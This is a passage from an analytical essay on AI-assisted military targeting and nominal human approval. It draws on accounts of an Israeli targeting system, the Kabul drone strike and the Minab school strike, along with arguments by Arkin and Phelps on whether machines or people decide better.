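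According to the officers, the army approved wide use of the system after intelligence staff checked a sample of several hundred by hand and found it right in about 90% of cases. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure the target was a man. He felt he added nothing except "a stamp of approval". If the 90% figure held for all 37,000 people on the list, around 3,700 were wrongly marked, and checking that a target is male would catch very few of them.

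The officers also said that the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant in that period, and that it often bombed the men at home because they were easier to find there.

The Israeli military denied much of this. It said it did not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently. It also rejected the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. Abraham's sources were anonymous, and outsiders have not seen the system or its records, but similar accounts from six officers are still substantial evidence. In both versions, a person approved the targets, but the versions differ on what that person did before approving them.

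If the officers' account is accurate, the 20-second check left out most of the legal question. It established that the target was male, which is no evidence that he was a fighter. The officer had no time to consider the ethical question, and someone senior had already answered it by deciding how many civilian deaths were acceptable in a strike on a junior militant. People, rather than the software, also answered the moral question when they decided to strike men at home. Better software might have prevented some of the 3,700 mistakes, but the correctly identified men would still have been struck in houses with their families inside.

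### What better sensors could mend

The Kabul strike was mainly a factual mistake. A sensor that could tell water from explosives would have saved Ahmadi's family, and a program that spotted the child in the video and raised an alarm might have too. Machines are better than tired people at finding a small figure in a video. That is a good reason to give the commander such a program, but a weaker reason to let the program decide whether to strike, because a machine given the same tip about a white Corolla might have identified the same target with as much confidence.

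Minab is harder to classify. The school was mislabeled on the target list, though the correct label had been in an American file for years. A new sensor would not have helped, because the officers had chosen not to wait for a check. An autonomous weapon working from the same list would also have destroyed the school. Engineers could build a system that blocks the release of any target whose information is more than, say, six months old. Somebody would then have to decide whether commanders may override it, and the officers in Cohen's account wanted speed.

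In failures of conscience, people know the facts and act badly anyway, or choose not to find them out. The marine who would stay silent about a killing is an example, and Arkin has used the 2006 survey to argue that robots could do better. He has a point about abuses that come from rage. But most of the abuses that troops admitted were insults, blows and broken property, which happen in work that armies don't want autonomous weapons for. The limit of 15 or 20 civilian deaths, if the officers described it correctly, was a policy that officers chose, not a decision made in fear under fire. A machine would apply it to every target without checking whether it was too high.

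Soldiers might not ask either, and the survey suggests that many would keep quiet. Phelps could reply that he only claims people *can* answer the ethical and moral questions, not that they always do. Warner and colleagues give him some support, since a few discussions with leaders seem to have made soldiers much more willing to report a comrade. But this ability doesn't protect anyone when people fail to use it, and they often do, so his argument needs more than a person's presence. The strike cell commander in Kabul, for example, had eight hours of video but nobody assigned to disagree with him.

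These cases don't show that a machine would have done better. Two strikes that went wrong don't establish a human error rate to compare with a machine's. The cases do show that a rule requiring a person to approve each attack is easy to satisfy. People approved the strikes on Ahmadi's car and the school in Minab, and an officer approved the names after 20 seconds.
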